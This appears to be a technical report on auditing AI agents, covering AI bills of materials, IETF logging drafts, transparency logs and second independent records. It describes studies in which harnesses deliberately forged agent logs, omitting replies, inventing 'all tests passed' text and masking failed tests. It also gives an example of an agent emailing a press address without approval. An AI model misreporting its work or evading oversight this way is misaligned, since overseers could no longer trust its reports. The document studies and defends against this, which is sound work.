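An agent's behaviour depends on things that an ordinary SBOM doesn't cover, such as the model's weights and training data, the instructions the agent receives, and the outside services it can call. Both formats are expanding to include them.

SPDX (2024) covers AI models and datasets in version 3.0.1. The first release candidate for version 3.1, which SPDX (2026) put out for testing in January, adds services and operations. CycloneDX lists machine learning models as components and external interfaces as services. A service entry can give the service's address, the authentication it requires, what data it exchanges and in which direction, and whether that data crosses a trust boundary.

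CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with formal approval expected in December. It will let an author declare which tools an agent may call and where a person must give approval, and separately record what the agent has been observed to do. Each finding will come with its basis, including the technique, the evidence, the level of confidence and the party asserting it. A supplier and an independent auditor will then be able to record conflicting findings in the same document under their own names.

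Governments have concentrated on models and data. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for AI systems, building on an outline from the year before. The document lists thirteen elements for a model, including its producer, version, hash and training, and ten for a dataset. Tools and the interfaces of external services have no elements of their own and appear only as examples under broader headings. Prompts have no element at all, although an agent's standing instructions can change its behaviour as much as a new model can. The group considered adding an element for a system's level of autonomy but decided against it. CISA's general guidance, published two months later, adds nothing specific to AI and refers readers to the G7 document.

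*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) outlines an "Agent Bill of Materials" to fill the gap. It would list system prompts, the agent's initial memory contents, and tool servers with their permissions. It is a concept and has no working generator.

Existing generators produce very different lists. *AgentFlow* (2026), which presents its own generator, compares three others. One listed 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages, but included no agents, prompts or tools. Another found 971 components, including agents and prompts, but no links between them. The third found 141 components and 22 links, most of them between an agent and its model. Without links, an auditor can see that a company has five agents and a payment tool, but not which agents can use the tool.

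Much of the information in these inventories about other companies' models is also copied from those companies. The generator in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) builds its entries from the public model card and repository. In a trial at a large software company, described in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), automatic collection from such public sources filled only 40 percent of the fields for third-party models.

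### An inventory for the laptop purchase

Part of the inventory for the purchasing agent might look like this, with invented version numbers:

| Component | Version | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 4.1, from the company's own build | Complete list attached |
| Agent's instructions | Revision 12, text withheld | None |
| Supplier database | 9.2, from the installed copy | Complete list attached |
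| Price tool | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hosted model | "Model M-2", declared by the provider; hash of the weights unknown | Unknown |
| Payment gateway | Interface version 7, declared by the operator | Unknown |

The company has a name for the hosted model's version, "M-2", but cannot check it, so the version is neither known nor unknown in CISA's sense. Recording only "M-2" would make it look as reliable as the database's version, which the company read from its own installation. CycloneDX lets an author cite the source of an individual piece of information, so the company can attribute the name to the provider.

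"Unknown" also covers two different situations here. The operator of the price tool may never have compiled a list of its dependencies, while the model's provider almost certainly knows what its service runs on but doesn't tell customers. CISA's distinction between unknown and withheld depends only on what the SBOM's author knows. The company is the author and knows neither list, so "unknown" is the correct entry for both. An auditor would still want to know that one of the answers exists and who has it, so the company can add that in a note.

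A bill of materials lists components, so it leaves out the employee who edits the draft. A CycloneDX 2.0 inventory could include a requirement that a person approve each order, but that wouldn't show that anyone approved this one.

If the agent bought forty laptops last Tuesday at too high a price, the auditor couldn't determine from the inventory what prices the tool returned, whether the agent skipped the comparison, or which supplier the employee removed. The inventory would be the same for a sound purchase made on Monday.

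The inventory may not describe Tuesday's system correctly. CISA recommends a new SBOM for each new version of the software, but the provider can replace the model behind the name "M-2" without the company releasing a new version, and the company can't update its inventory if it doesn't know about the change. The price tool's operator can do the same. The company can at least log the inventory's hash when a run starts and any version names the outside services return during it. The auditor then knows which edition of the inventory the company was relying on, and can see any version name that had changed by the day of the purchase.

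## What agent logging proposals record at each handoff

To find out what happened in Tuesday's purchase, the auditor needs a record of events, but several companies may each hold part of it. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket and no right to cancel. All three companies may keep logs, but if nobody can join them, the user can't tell which agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

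A draft for the IETF proposes a way to join agent logs. It defines who should record what and how the records connect, but leaves the exact formats to later documents.

### Separate records for the user, the agent and the service

In this design, each party records its own behaviour, with no central observer. The user's software records requests and approvals. The agent records its decisions, its actions and any authority it passes on. An outside service records each request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reports sending. This makes the service a *second writer*, a party outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the same events. The auditor can then see where the service's record of a call differs from the agent's.

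The draft proposes four types of record:

| Record | What it captures | Example from the laptop purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals, refusals, and conversations between agents | The request to buy laptops |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it took effect | The call to the price tool |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what, and with what limits | The agent lets the hosted model's service read the offers until 10:30 |
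| Authorization transition | A change in what someone may do | The agent gains permission to place one order |

The last type exists because an agent's permissions can change many times during a run. An auditor can replay these records in sequence to work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

Every record carries a trace identifier, which is the same for the whole run, and a parent identifier, which points to an earlier event that led to this one. The agent sends both with each request, for example in a web header or inside the token that proves its permission. The companies don't need a common database, because an auditor can collect the records later and join them by their identifiers, provided that every party passed the identifiers on.

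### One handoff in the laptop purchase

In step 3, the agent hands the prices to another company's hosted model, which writes a comparison. With the fields from Kühlewind and Birkholz's example and invented values, the harness's action record would look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Event identifier | act-3 |
| Trace identifier | purchase-77 |
| Parent identifier | int-1, the request that started the purchase |
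| Time | Tuesday, 10:00 |
| Actor | Purchasing agent |
| On behalf of | Purchasing department |
| Action | Call to the hosted model, operation "compare offers" |
| Delegation chain | Purchasing department, purchasing agent |
| Authorization | May call the model until 11:00 |

An auditor can use this to learn who called whom, on whose behalf, and with what permission, but not which prices the model received or what it wrote.

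The record also doesn't connect the comparison to the price lookup in step 2. In the draft's example, an action's parent identifier points to the interaction that motivated it, which here is the original request. To connect the two steps, the auditor would need matching hashes of the prices, like those in-toto uses. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend that action records refer to tool outputs by hash, but their example has no field for the hash. They describe the field names as placeholders, so a finished format may include one.

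The example also has no field for who wrote the record. One passage of the draft assigns action records to the agent, while another describes them as captured at the boundary where the action took effect. The record for step 3 could therefore come from the company's harness or the model's provider, and an auditor would give their accounts very different weight. Without a field identifying the writer, the auditor could mistake the harness's account for independent evidence. One of the draft's proposed work items is a format that distinguishes the signer of a record from the agent it describes.

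If the provider takes part, it writes its own record under "purchase-77" and can add details that only it knows, such as which weights ran. If its service is a sub-agent that searches the web, the company's agent also writes a delegation record with the narrower permissions it granted. The sub-agent passes the trace identifier to the search service, so the auditor can find those steps too. If the provider keeps no such records, the auditor has only the harness's record.

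### Attestations and receipts for log records

Kühlewind and Birkholz add two optional kinds of support for a record. The first is attestation, which can be as simple as the agent signing its own record. For stronger evidence, the software that writes the record runs on trusted hardware, and a verifier appraises the hardware's evidence under RATS, the IETF's remote attestation architecture. The record then includes the verifier's result, or a reference to it, so an auditor can see what software was running at the time.

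The second is a receipt from a transparency log that follows SCITT, the IETF's architecture for such logs. It prevents the writer from later denying or altering the record. Under the draft, important records should go to the log before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as the network allows, because a company can edit its records until it registers them.

The laptop company runs its harness on ordinary servers, so it can sign the record of step 3 and get a receipt but has no hardware evidence to attach. Trusted hardware for the harness would cover only the harness's side of the call, because the model runs on the provider's machines. In a dispute, the receipt would still show that the company committed to this account on Tuesday, before anyone complained about the price.

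*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) assigns the running of the log to an independent custodian, while the company operating the agent signs the records. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal, a company worried that a log or verifier might be compromised can register its records with several logs and check that the logs agree.

### Recording that evidence is missing

An action record may carry evidence about the environment in which the action ran. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that the absence of such evidence "is itself an audit-relevant fact and can be recorded". An auditor working after the payment can use a record that notes where evidence is missing, whereas in-toto would stop at that point.

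However, the provision is optional and only half a sentence long, and the draft's examples contain neither a field for it nor a list of possible reasons. If a record has no evidence attached, a reader can't tell whether the writer had none, forgot to attach it, or removed it. Readers of a bill of materials have the same problem with a blank field.

A *gap entry* would resolve some of this by stating which evidence is missing and why. For step 2, the company could record that the price tool's reply has no signature because the operator never built signing. For step 3, it could record that it has neither the provider's log of the call nor an attestation of the weights, because the provider doesn't offer them to customers. The auditor would then know that the price tool's operator has no old signature to supply, but that the provider may have a log it could release. But the company writes these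 reasons itself, and a harness could be built to discard a signature and record that none arrived.

Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems their architecture does not solve, including the alignment of the model behind the agent, since an accurate log can describe bad behaviour. Another is a hostile service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary. The company can log its call to such a service, but has no second account to compare with its own. In the log, a service that refuses will often look the same as one whose operator never thought to keep records.

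The operators of all the roles could still collude to write false records that agree with one another. Fewer parties may be enough to falsify a single step. Only the company and the provider saw the call in step 3, so if they agreed on a false account before registering it, the transparency log would preserve that account.

The September version of the draft also allows a less independent arrangement, in which each agent runs its own record store and sends copies to the other agent's store over their existing connection. This saves the companies from setting up a separate service, but according to the draft it requires more trust in whoever runs both the agent and the store. Unlike with a purely private log, the other side holds a copy and could expose later changes, although the two sides together could still change both copies.

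### How other proposals handle the same handoff

Two other IETF drafts are relevant. AIMS covers how agents identify themselves and get permission. It grew out of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a signed file format for an agent's conversations and tool calls.

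OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard that many companies use to monitor software, has conventions for generative AI. PROV-AGENT, a 2025 research project, records agents' work as a provenance graph. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) covers a model's lifecycle, from training data to incidents after release. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) focuses on disputes between companies.

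| Proposal | Who writes | What connects organisations | What happens at a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Each company that deploys agents or services | Correlation identifiers and stable identities | The minimum fields include none for missing evidence |
| Conversation records | The software that records the session | A common format with session and entry identifiers | The author of an entry can be "unknown" |
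| OpenTelemetry | Each operator's own software | A trace identifier that services pass on | The operator has to add its own marker |
| PROV-AGENT | The software that runs the workflow | Links in a shared graph | A missing link leaves the reason open |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Software, and people who approve or waive something | Signed pointers to entries in another company's log | A waiver can explain an approved exception |
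| Agent Flight Recorder | One recorder per agent | The hash of the requesting agent's log entry | The recorder cannot detect events that never reached it |

The July IETF draft that preceded AIMS requires tamper-evident records with seven items: the agent, whoever it acts for, the resource, the requested action and the decision on it, the time with a correlation identifier, the risk assessment behind the decision, and any later revocation. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that AIMS requires the action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A compliant record of step 5 could therefore show that the agent asked to place an order and got permission, but omit the supplier, quantity and price, which the auditor would have to get from the payment gateway.

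Conversation records contain much more, with separate entries for user messages, model replies, tool calls, tool results and, where available, the model's reasoning. One goal of the format is to assure readers that the recording matches the actual conversation. The signature protects the recording from later changes, but the recording's initial accuracy depends on the software that made it, and the field that identifies this software is optional. Companies may add their own fields, so the laptop company could include gap entries, though other companies' tools wouldn't be able to interpret them.

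Much software already supports OpenTelemetry. Its conventions for generative AI include both the model name the customer requested and the name the provider returned, so an auditor could notice if the provider answered a request for "M-2" under a different name. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that monitoring tools of this kind assume a cooperative operator who produces, reads and can edit the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz see the web standard for passing trace identifiers between services as a possible basis for audit logs, but it would need fields for identity, delegation and permissions.

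PROV-AGENT extends a general web vocabulary for provenance so that prompts, replies and tool calls belong to the same graph as the data they used and produced. In step 3, this graph would provide the link between the comparison and the prices that the action record lacks. The workflow's operator still writes the graph, so an auditor has to decide whether to believe it.

Ojewale and colleagues come closest to a gap entry that someone takes responsibility for. Their design lets a person record a waiver, which is an approved departure from the usual controls, with its owner, reasons, scope and time limit. The laptop company's head of purchasing could waive the requirement for signed prices for six months and explain why. A waiver suits a permanent gap like the price tool's missing signature, but it isn't a way to explain why the record of a particular call is missing. For handoffs between companies,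 they propose signed pointers. The provider could publish the location and identifier of its log entry for step 3, with a model version and some hashes, and keep the rest private.

They also say that an auditor who replays a log's hash chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated it. But when Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, a hash chain alone missed edits and deletions of the last event, because no later entry contained its hash. It also missed every fork, in which a company keeps two versions of its history and shows them to different people. Ojewale and colleagues suggest linking the log to an outside timestamping or transparency service as an additional protection, which could address both problems.

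The Agent Flight Recorder groups events into batches and publishes one short hash per batch on a public blockchain, so two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whose log to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be better for companies that have already agreed on an auditor. In their tests, the recorder with all its layers caught every edit, deletion, reordering and fork, and added about 48 microseconds per event. They estimate that publishing hashes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap network.

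The recorder stores what the agent intended, what it ran and what changed in separate fields, which also makes the log easier to search. In one test, a text search of an ordinary log for guardrail checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one. The test used planted failures and a very basic log for comparison, so a good commercial monitoring tool might do much better than the text search. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not aim to guarantee a complete log, since an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no record to protect.

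### Where the drafts stand

An individual or a working group can submit an IETF draft, which is not a standard and expires after six months unless someone revises it. The first version of Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, dates from May 2026. The September version replaced it, expires on 11 March 2027, and is still an individual draft. On 6 July, the IETF declined Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), a request for a session towards forming a working group.

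AIMS has more institutional support. The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft, which AIMS has replaced. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele issued a new version of their format on 31 August, two days after the February version was due to expire. Emirdag's April draft was due to expire on 15 October.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The words "must" and "required" in these drafts create no legal duty, but Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. After a 2026 amendment, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

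Article 12 is much less specific than the technical proposals. Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. It lists detailed contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 19 sets a minimum retention period of six months. After comparing the Act with other rules, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele recommend keeping conversation records for at least twelve months. That satisfies the payment card industry's rule, but US federal cloud services must keep logs for twelve months in active storage and another eighteen in an archive.

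Two standards cover logging in more detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international project on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that covers logging together with transparency and human oversight. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements only after the European Commission has published a reference to the finished standard.

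An agent that buys office laptops probably isn't high-risk under the Act. Its logs may matter more under rules that aren't about AI. Kühlewind and Birkholz mention the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts and the EU's payment services directive, under which transactions must be attributable, authorised and auditable.

### The privacy cost of linked records

The identifiers that let an auditor follow a purchase also let other parties follow it. A service that receives the trace identifier can recognise requests from the same run and estimate the size of the workflow. It can also see who acted earlier from the delegation chain, and how the work is organised from the parent identifiers. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that people already use such data from ordinary monitoring systems to profile accounts and gather information for attacks. In the laptop purchase, the price tool's operator could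 learn which department was buying and how often, and might raise its prices.

The draft suggests using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting identifiers so that only certain auditors can read them. At the company's boundary, the agent could also replace the delegation chain with a meaningless code and keep the key inside the company. Outsiders then learn less, but the auditor can join the records only if the company still has the key and is willing to share it.

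Most of these proposals log hashes of prompts and replies, while the company keeps the text itself under tighter control. An auditor can later check the text against the hash, but only if the text still exists. Anyone can recover predictable content, such as a laptop price, by hashing every plausible value and looking for a match, unless the company adds a random secret before hashing. Even a well-protected hash in a public log reveals that something happened at a certain time.

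The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't open the rest. But each event's key is derived from a key for the whole batch, and if a court orders the company to hand over the batch key, the recipient can read everything in that batch. The company can make old records unreadable by destroying the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether that counts as deletion under European data protection law.

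Another option, proposed in IETF slides on storing agents' conversation records, is to delete a single reasoning entry that contains personal data and keep the rest of the trace. An auditor who later finds the gap can't tell a privacy deletion from a cover-up unless the company records what it removed, when and why.

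## Why a signed log cannot show what it leaves out

An auditor who finds a marked deletion at least knows that something is missing. But if the purchasing agent asked the outside tool for prices twice and the harness recorded only one request, the hash chain and signature still verify, and the log looks exactly like that of a purchase with a single request.

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written, and it is complete if every event of the relevant kind has an entry. Signatures and hash chains protect only integrity. Zhao borrows a related distinction from financial auditors, who check both that the recorded events happened and that the books contain every event.

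A missing entry is harder to detect than a missing detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026), the framework that Zhao builds on, gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. An auditor can see that those details are absent, but needs another source for the total number of calls to know what share of them the log contains.

### Three verdicts on a claim

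Zhao gives the invented example of a firm whose agent summarises files and emails documents. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Nobody can check this claim, because it doesn't specify a policy, period or records. Zhao rewrites it to say that whenever the agent emailed an attachment outside the firm in March 2026, a signed-in person had already approved a permission covering that email. There are three records to check this against: the agent's log of what it sends, an authorization server's log of permissions, and the delivery log of a mail gateway that every external email has to pass through.

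The auditor and the firm agree in advance on how to reach a verdict:

- The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish a single violation. If the violation consists of something absent, such as a missing permission, the log that should contain it has to be complete for that period.
- The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records capture every relevant email, and each email complied.
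- Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

One email in the case clearly complied. The server logged a person's approval three seconds before the agent sent the email, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the approved recipient. The auditor still has to match every other delivery in March. Another email is enough to refute the claim. The gateway delivered it to a press address, and the server's complete log has no permission that covers it. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the policy requires an approval on the server for that recipient and attachment.

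For a third email, the agent's log lists no permission, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The permission may have existed even though no surviving record contains it, so Zhao calls this email undecidable and treats the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. That verdict is correct on the evidence, but it gives a dishonest firm a reason to lose logs, since "undecidable" sounds much better than "contradicted". Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle the question. A customer could settle that in the contract, for instance by refusing to pay for actions whose records the firm has lost.

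The agent's log has a valid signature and an intact hash chain, and it lists three external emails with attachments. The gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The signed log doesn't show which of these happened. A gateway record of which program had connected could help, but the gateway didn't keep one, so this email is undecidable too.

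### Two histories with the same log

The fourth email was discovered only because the gateway kept its own list. Zhao proves that without an independent record like this, an auditor can never properly declare such a claim supported.

The proof assumes that the agent and the team running it write their own log and may sign it. They may omit actions from the log but never invent any. Independent parties, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the agent's team cannot alter or forge those records. A *world* is one possible history, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A rule for reaching verdicts is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

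A sound rule must return "undecidable" when two possible worlds have exactly the same records but the claim is true in one and false in the other (Zhao's lemma). The verdict depends only on the records, so it must be the same in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true.

An auditor who has only the agent's log cannot establish from it that every email in March had a valid permission. Even if that claim were true, adding one unapproved email that the team didn't log would make it false without changing the log. The same could be true of any log the team might hand over, no matter how long or tidy it is.

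A signature doesn't reveal the extra email because the team signs only the entries it writes, and the email changes neither those entries nor their hashes. If an outside party held a copy of the latest hash, that copy would expose a later deletion, but not an email that never entered the log.

Refuting the claim takes much less evidence. If the records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete log of permissions contains none that covers it, the claim is false whatever else happened. But records of a thousand authorized emails cannot rule out an unauthorized one that nobody logged.

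Some of the assumptions are unrealistic. For example, real harnesses can invent entries as well as omit them. Allowing for this only adds possible worlds, so it cannot make a signed log more persuasive. It can weaken a refutation, which may depend on the agent's own entry to show that the agent sent the email. The assumption that the independent parties are accurate and independent matters more. If the gateway's staff help the agent's team hide an email, the second record provides little evidence.

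Zhao's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The gateway's log can support the claim about March only if no email can bypass the gateway. The case uses made-up records, and Zhao has not tested how well auditors would do with the method.

In the laptop purchase, an auditor cannot decide whether the agent requested prices only once, because only the harness recorded the requests. The auditor can check whether the agent placed one order through the payment gateway by reading the gateway's log. It is harder to check that the agent bought nothing else. If the agent also has a company card number, the gateway's log won't include purchases it makes by typing that number into a supplier's website.

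### Entries lost by accident

Logs also lose entries by accident. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured the losses when several writers added entries to the same log at once. The log lost 9.66 percent of entries with two writers, 21.93 percent with four, and 31.32 percent with eight. Twelve lines were also garbled, and the software that read the log skipped malformed lines without a warning.

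The same system had recorded every step in Jing's main benchmark, where it handled cases one at a time. A developer who tested only that way would have concluded that the log was complete. Jing fixed the problem by allowing only one writer to use the file at a time and forcing each entry onto the disk before continuing. The log then lost no entries in any of the repeated tests, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Agents that run several tools or sub-agents in parallel can easily lose log entries in the same way.

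A crash can remove entries from a hash chain without breaking it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent may make each tool call and adds every decision to a chain. Databases can be set to confirm an entry before it is safely on disk, which is faster. With that setting, crashing the database in five runs destroyed the records of seven decisions that the service had already delivered. All the chains still verified, because the lost entries were the newest ones, which a hash chain alone doesn't protect. Shaw found the losses by comparing the chains with a list that the requesting software had kept.

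When the service instead saved each decision to disk before answering, no delivered decision went missing in Shaw's 70 runs, which covered 13 kinds of fault. Saving the entry took about 45 percent of the server's time per decision at low load, and a single customer could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second on the laptop Shaw used. That seems fast enough for buying laptops, but perhaps not for a large fleet of busy agents.

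Saving first creates a smaller, opposite problem, because the log can contain permissions for calls that never ran. In those runs, 287 requests got no answer although the service had recorded a decision, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second limit at which the agent's software normally gives up. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a recorded permission as proof that the call ran.

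Shaw's system also implements a form of gap entry. A company can allow some calls to proceed while the decision service is down. Before such a call runs, the agent's software saves a marker to disk showing that the call had no decision. In tests of 17,810 calls, with either no fault or one of three kinds of crash, every call of this type that ran left either a decision or a marker.

A harness can also lose records during normal operation. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. If a reply contains more than one, the harness rejects it and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. *HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the records of 28 runs with one model, mostly for this reason. At least one call was missing in 19 of the runs. The saved records contained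 nothing false, and nothing in them showed that they were incomplete.

### Whether a reader can spot a false record

Dai and colleagues call a record "hearsay" if nothing backs it except the harness that wrote it. They examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but the harness wrote it, and one of these added a checksum that the harness also computed. The other 13 kept no such log.

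This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found in published descriptions of agent systems, and source code is better evidence than papers. However, AI models read the code. They had to quote the file and line behind each verdict, and a model from a second company also found no framework that qualified. People did not recheck the verdicts on this property. They rechecked a sample of verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26 of 33, just short of the 80 percent standard Dai and colleagues had set. The sample also consists mainly of programming agents and excludes closed-source products, which may keep better records.

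Dai and colleagues tested what a hash chain adds by giving one to a harness called aider and making the harness write a false record as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, which said that all the tests passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as Zhao's argument predicts.

A careful reader might still notice that a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues took 115 genuine records and removed, rewrote, or invented one message in a copy of each. Three AI models and a panel of twenty people then judged the altered and clean copies separately.

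| Reader | Altered records identified | Clean records wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught 85 percent of the false records, but it also flagged many honest ones. If one record in ten were false, more than four fifths of the records Gemini flagged would be honest. About half of those Claude flagged would be honest too, and Claude would miss half of the false records. These rates apply to careful forgeries, because Dai and colleagues kept revising the altered records until a separate test, which compared the two copies side by side, could no longer tell which was altered. Readers would probably catch clumsy changes more often.

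Omissions were especially hard to notice. Dai and colleagues asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether aider's records were faithful. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Claude recognised the added paragraph in all 14 runs when asked outright, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the paragraph every time as the agent's own report.

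Newer models may be better at detecting forgeries that leave traces, such as a result that doesn't fit the steps before it. But if the harness removes a reply and an honest run could have produced the remaining record, even a perfect reader of the log could not detect the removal. Zhao's lemma applies to any method that uses only the log.

Logs from a single writer are still useful for debugging. With the record, the three models correctly identified the software fault in 74 to 91 percent of runs, compared with 17 percent or less from the finished code alone. But they overstated the share of their citations that rested on something other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. A company that uses a model to review its agent logs should therefore be wary of the model's claims that other evidence confirms its findings.

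### The origin of the second record

Computer scientists have long known how to make such omissions detectable. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) designed *PeerReview* for networks whose computers belong to organisations that don't fully trust one another. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of agents, cites *PeerReview* as a direct predecessor of its records.

In PeerReview, every computer keeps its own hash-chained log. When computer A sends a message to computer B, A first logs the message and attaches a signed hash of that log entry. B logs the arrival and returns a signed hash of its own entry. Each side now has proof that the other recorded the exchange. If A later produces a log without the entry, the hashes in that log won't match the one A signed.

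Each computer also has witnesses, other computers that check it. They collect the hashes it has signed, request its log, and check that the hashes and log belong to one continuous history. They then feed the logged inputs into a reference copy of its software and compare the outputs with those in the log. If a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest one, the system eventually finds evidence against a responsible computer or keeps it under suspicion. An honest computer can always disprove a false accusation.

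These guarantees hold only if each computer or at least one of its witnesses is honest. A computer that stays silent can only be suspected, because its message may be late. Two dishonest computers can hide an exchange between themselves if it affects nobody else. PeerReview also can't check whether information from outside the network is true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. A price tool that returns a wrong price poses the same problem, even if its log is complete.

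Exchanging signed hashes would work well for agents. If the harness and the hosted model's provider both did this, neither could later remove the model call from its log unnoticed. Rerunning the software would be harder, because PeerReview requires programs that always give the same output for the same input. According to AUDITA, a later system called CSAR extended the approach to programs that use randomness by logging their random choices. For a hosted model, the provider would have to record and share those choices.

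### Comparing two accounts of the same run

Dai and colleagues built a second record that doesn't need every service to cooperate. A harness has to call the model and act on the computer where it works, so they placed recorders at both points, outside the harness's control. One sits between the harness and the model and copies every request and reply. The other records which programs start and which files change. Both write to an append-only ledger, and a public service timestamps the ledger's latest hash.

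Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. A message that is in the ledger but not in the record was omitted, and one that is in the record but not in the ledger was invented or rewritten by the harness. The software only matches text, so the comparison doesn't depend on anyone finding a message suspicious. Each log format needs a short rule for dividing the record into messages and a list of exemptions for text that the harness itself legitimately writes.

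The two checks found every missing reply and every invented paragraph in aider's 28 false records. This was an easy test, since Dai and colleagues knew what to expect. They then altered 115 records from runs they had not used to develop the rules, and checked each record by itself, as an auditor would. The checks found 109 of the alterations.

In that test, the comparison falsely flagged 37 of 115 clean records with the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand, and one after they added more. The second figure is weak evidence that the comparison is accurate, because a developer can make almost any check look accurate by exempting its mistakes after seeing them. Most of the 37 false alarms did share an innocent cause, though. The last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the recorder between the harness and the model cannot capture it.

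Their next test avoids this objection because they fixed the rules and exemptions before starting 84 runs with a model from another company. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged no invented or rewritten text in the 84 clean records. They reported missing messages in 15 clean records, but SWE-agent really had dropped those calls. The checks also flagged all 199 clean records from the last two tests when Dai and colleagues compared them with the ledger of a different task, so the rules weren't merely lenient. In later tests of two more harnesses under the same rules, the checks found 52 of 56 alterations and flagged no invented or rewritten text in 56 clean records.

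One of the two misses in the main test happened because the false result was in the last tool output, which the rules ignored to avoid false alarms. Someone who had read only the altered record would have believed that a failed software test had passed. An adversarial test also exposed a weakness in the checks, which Dai and colleagues repaired.

A record copied from the model's messages cannot reveal a false result that the model also received. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues arranged for any failed test result to be replaced with a passing one before it reached either the model or the record, so the two accounts agreed. The other recorder had logged that the test program ended with an error, which exposed the replacement in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. It flagged none of 14 control runs.

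That recorder captures only whether a program reports success or failure, not its output. If a purchasing harness changed a laptop's price from $900 to $1,100 before passing it to the model, the price request would still count as successful. The model's messages and the harness's log would both show $1,100. To detect the change, the auditor would need a copy of the price tool's original reply.

The ledger's operator could also rewrite it. To check their own ledger, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. All the runs came from one operator and covered fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each. Agents that work for days, or across several companies, have many more places where an action could go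 unrecorded.

### Second writers for the laptop purchase

The company could install recorders like these around its purchasing agent. They would help its own finance department if the team running the agent couldn't alter them. Zhao treats other teams in the same firm as independent in this sense. An insurer or a supplier in a dispute might not consider them independent, and would want a record kept by someone outside the company.

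The services that the agent calls could provide evidence of what the log leaves out. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt with hashes of what it received and what it returned. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a transparency log. The agent and its operator can neither forge the receipt nor prevent its publication. If the price tool did this, two receipts and only one log entry would immediately show that a request was missing from the agent's log.

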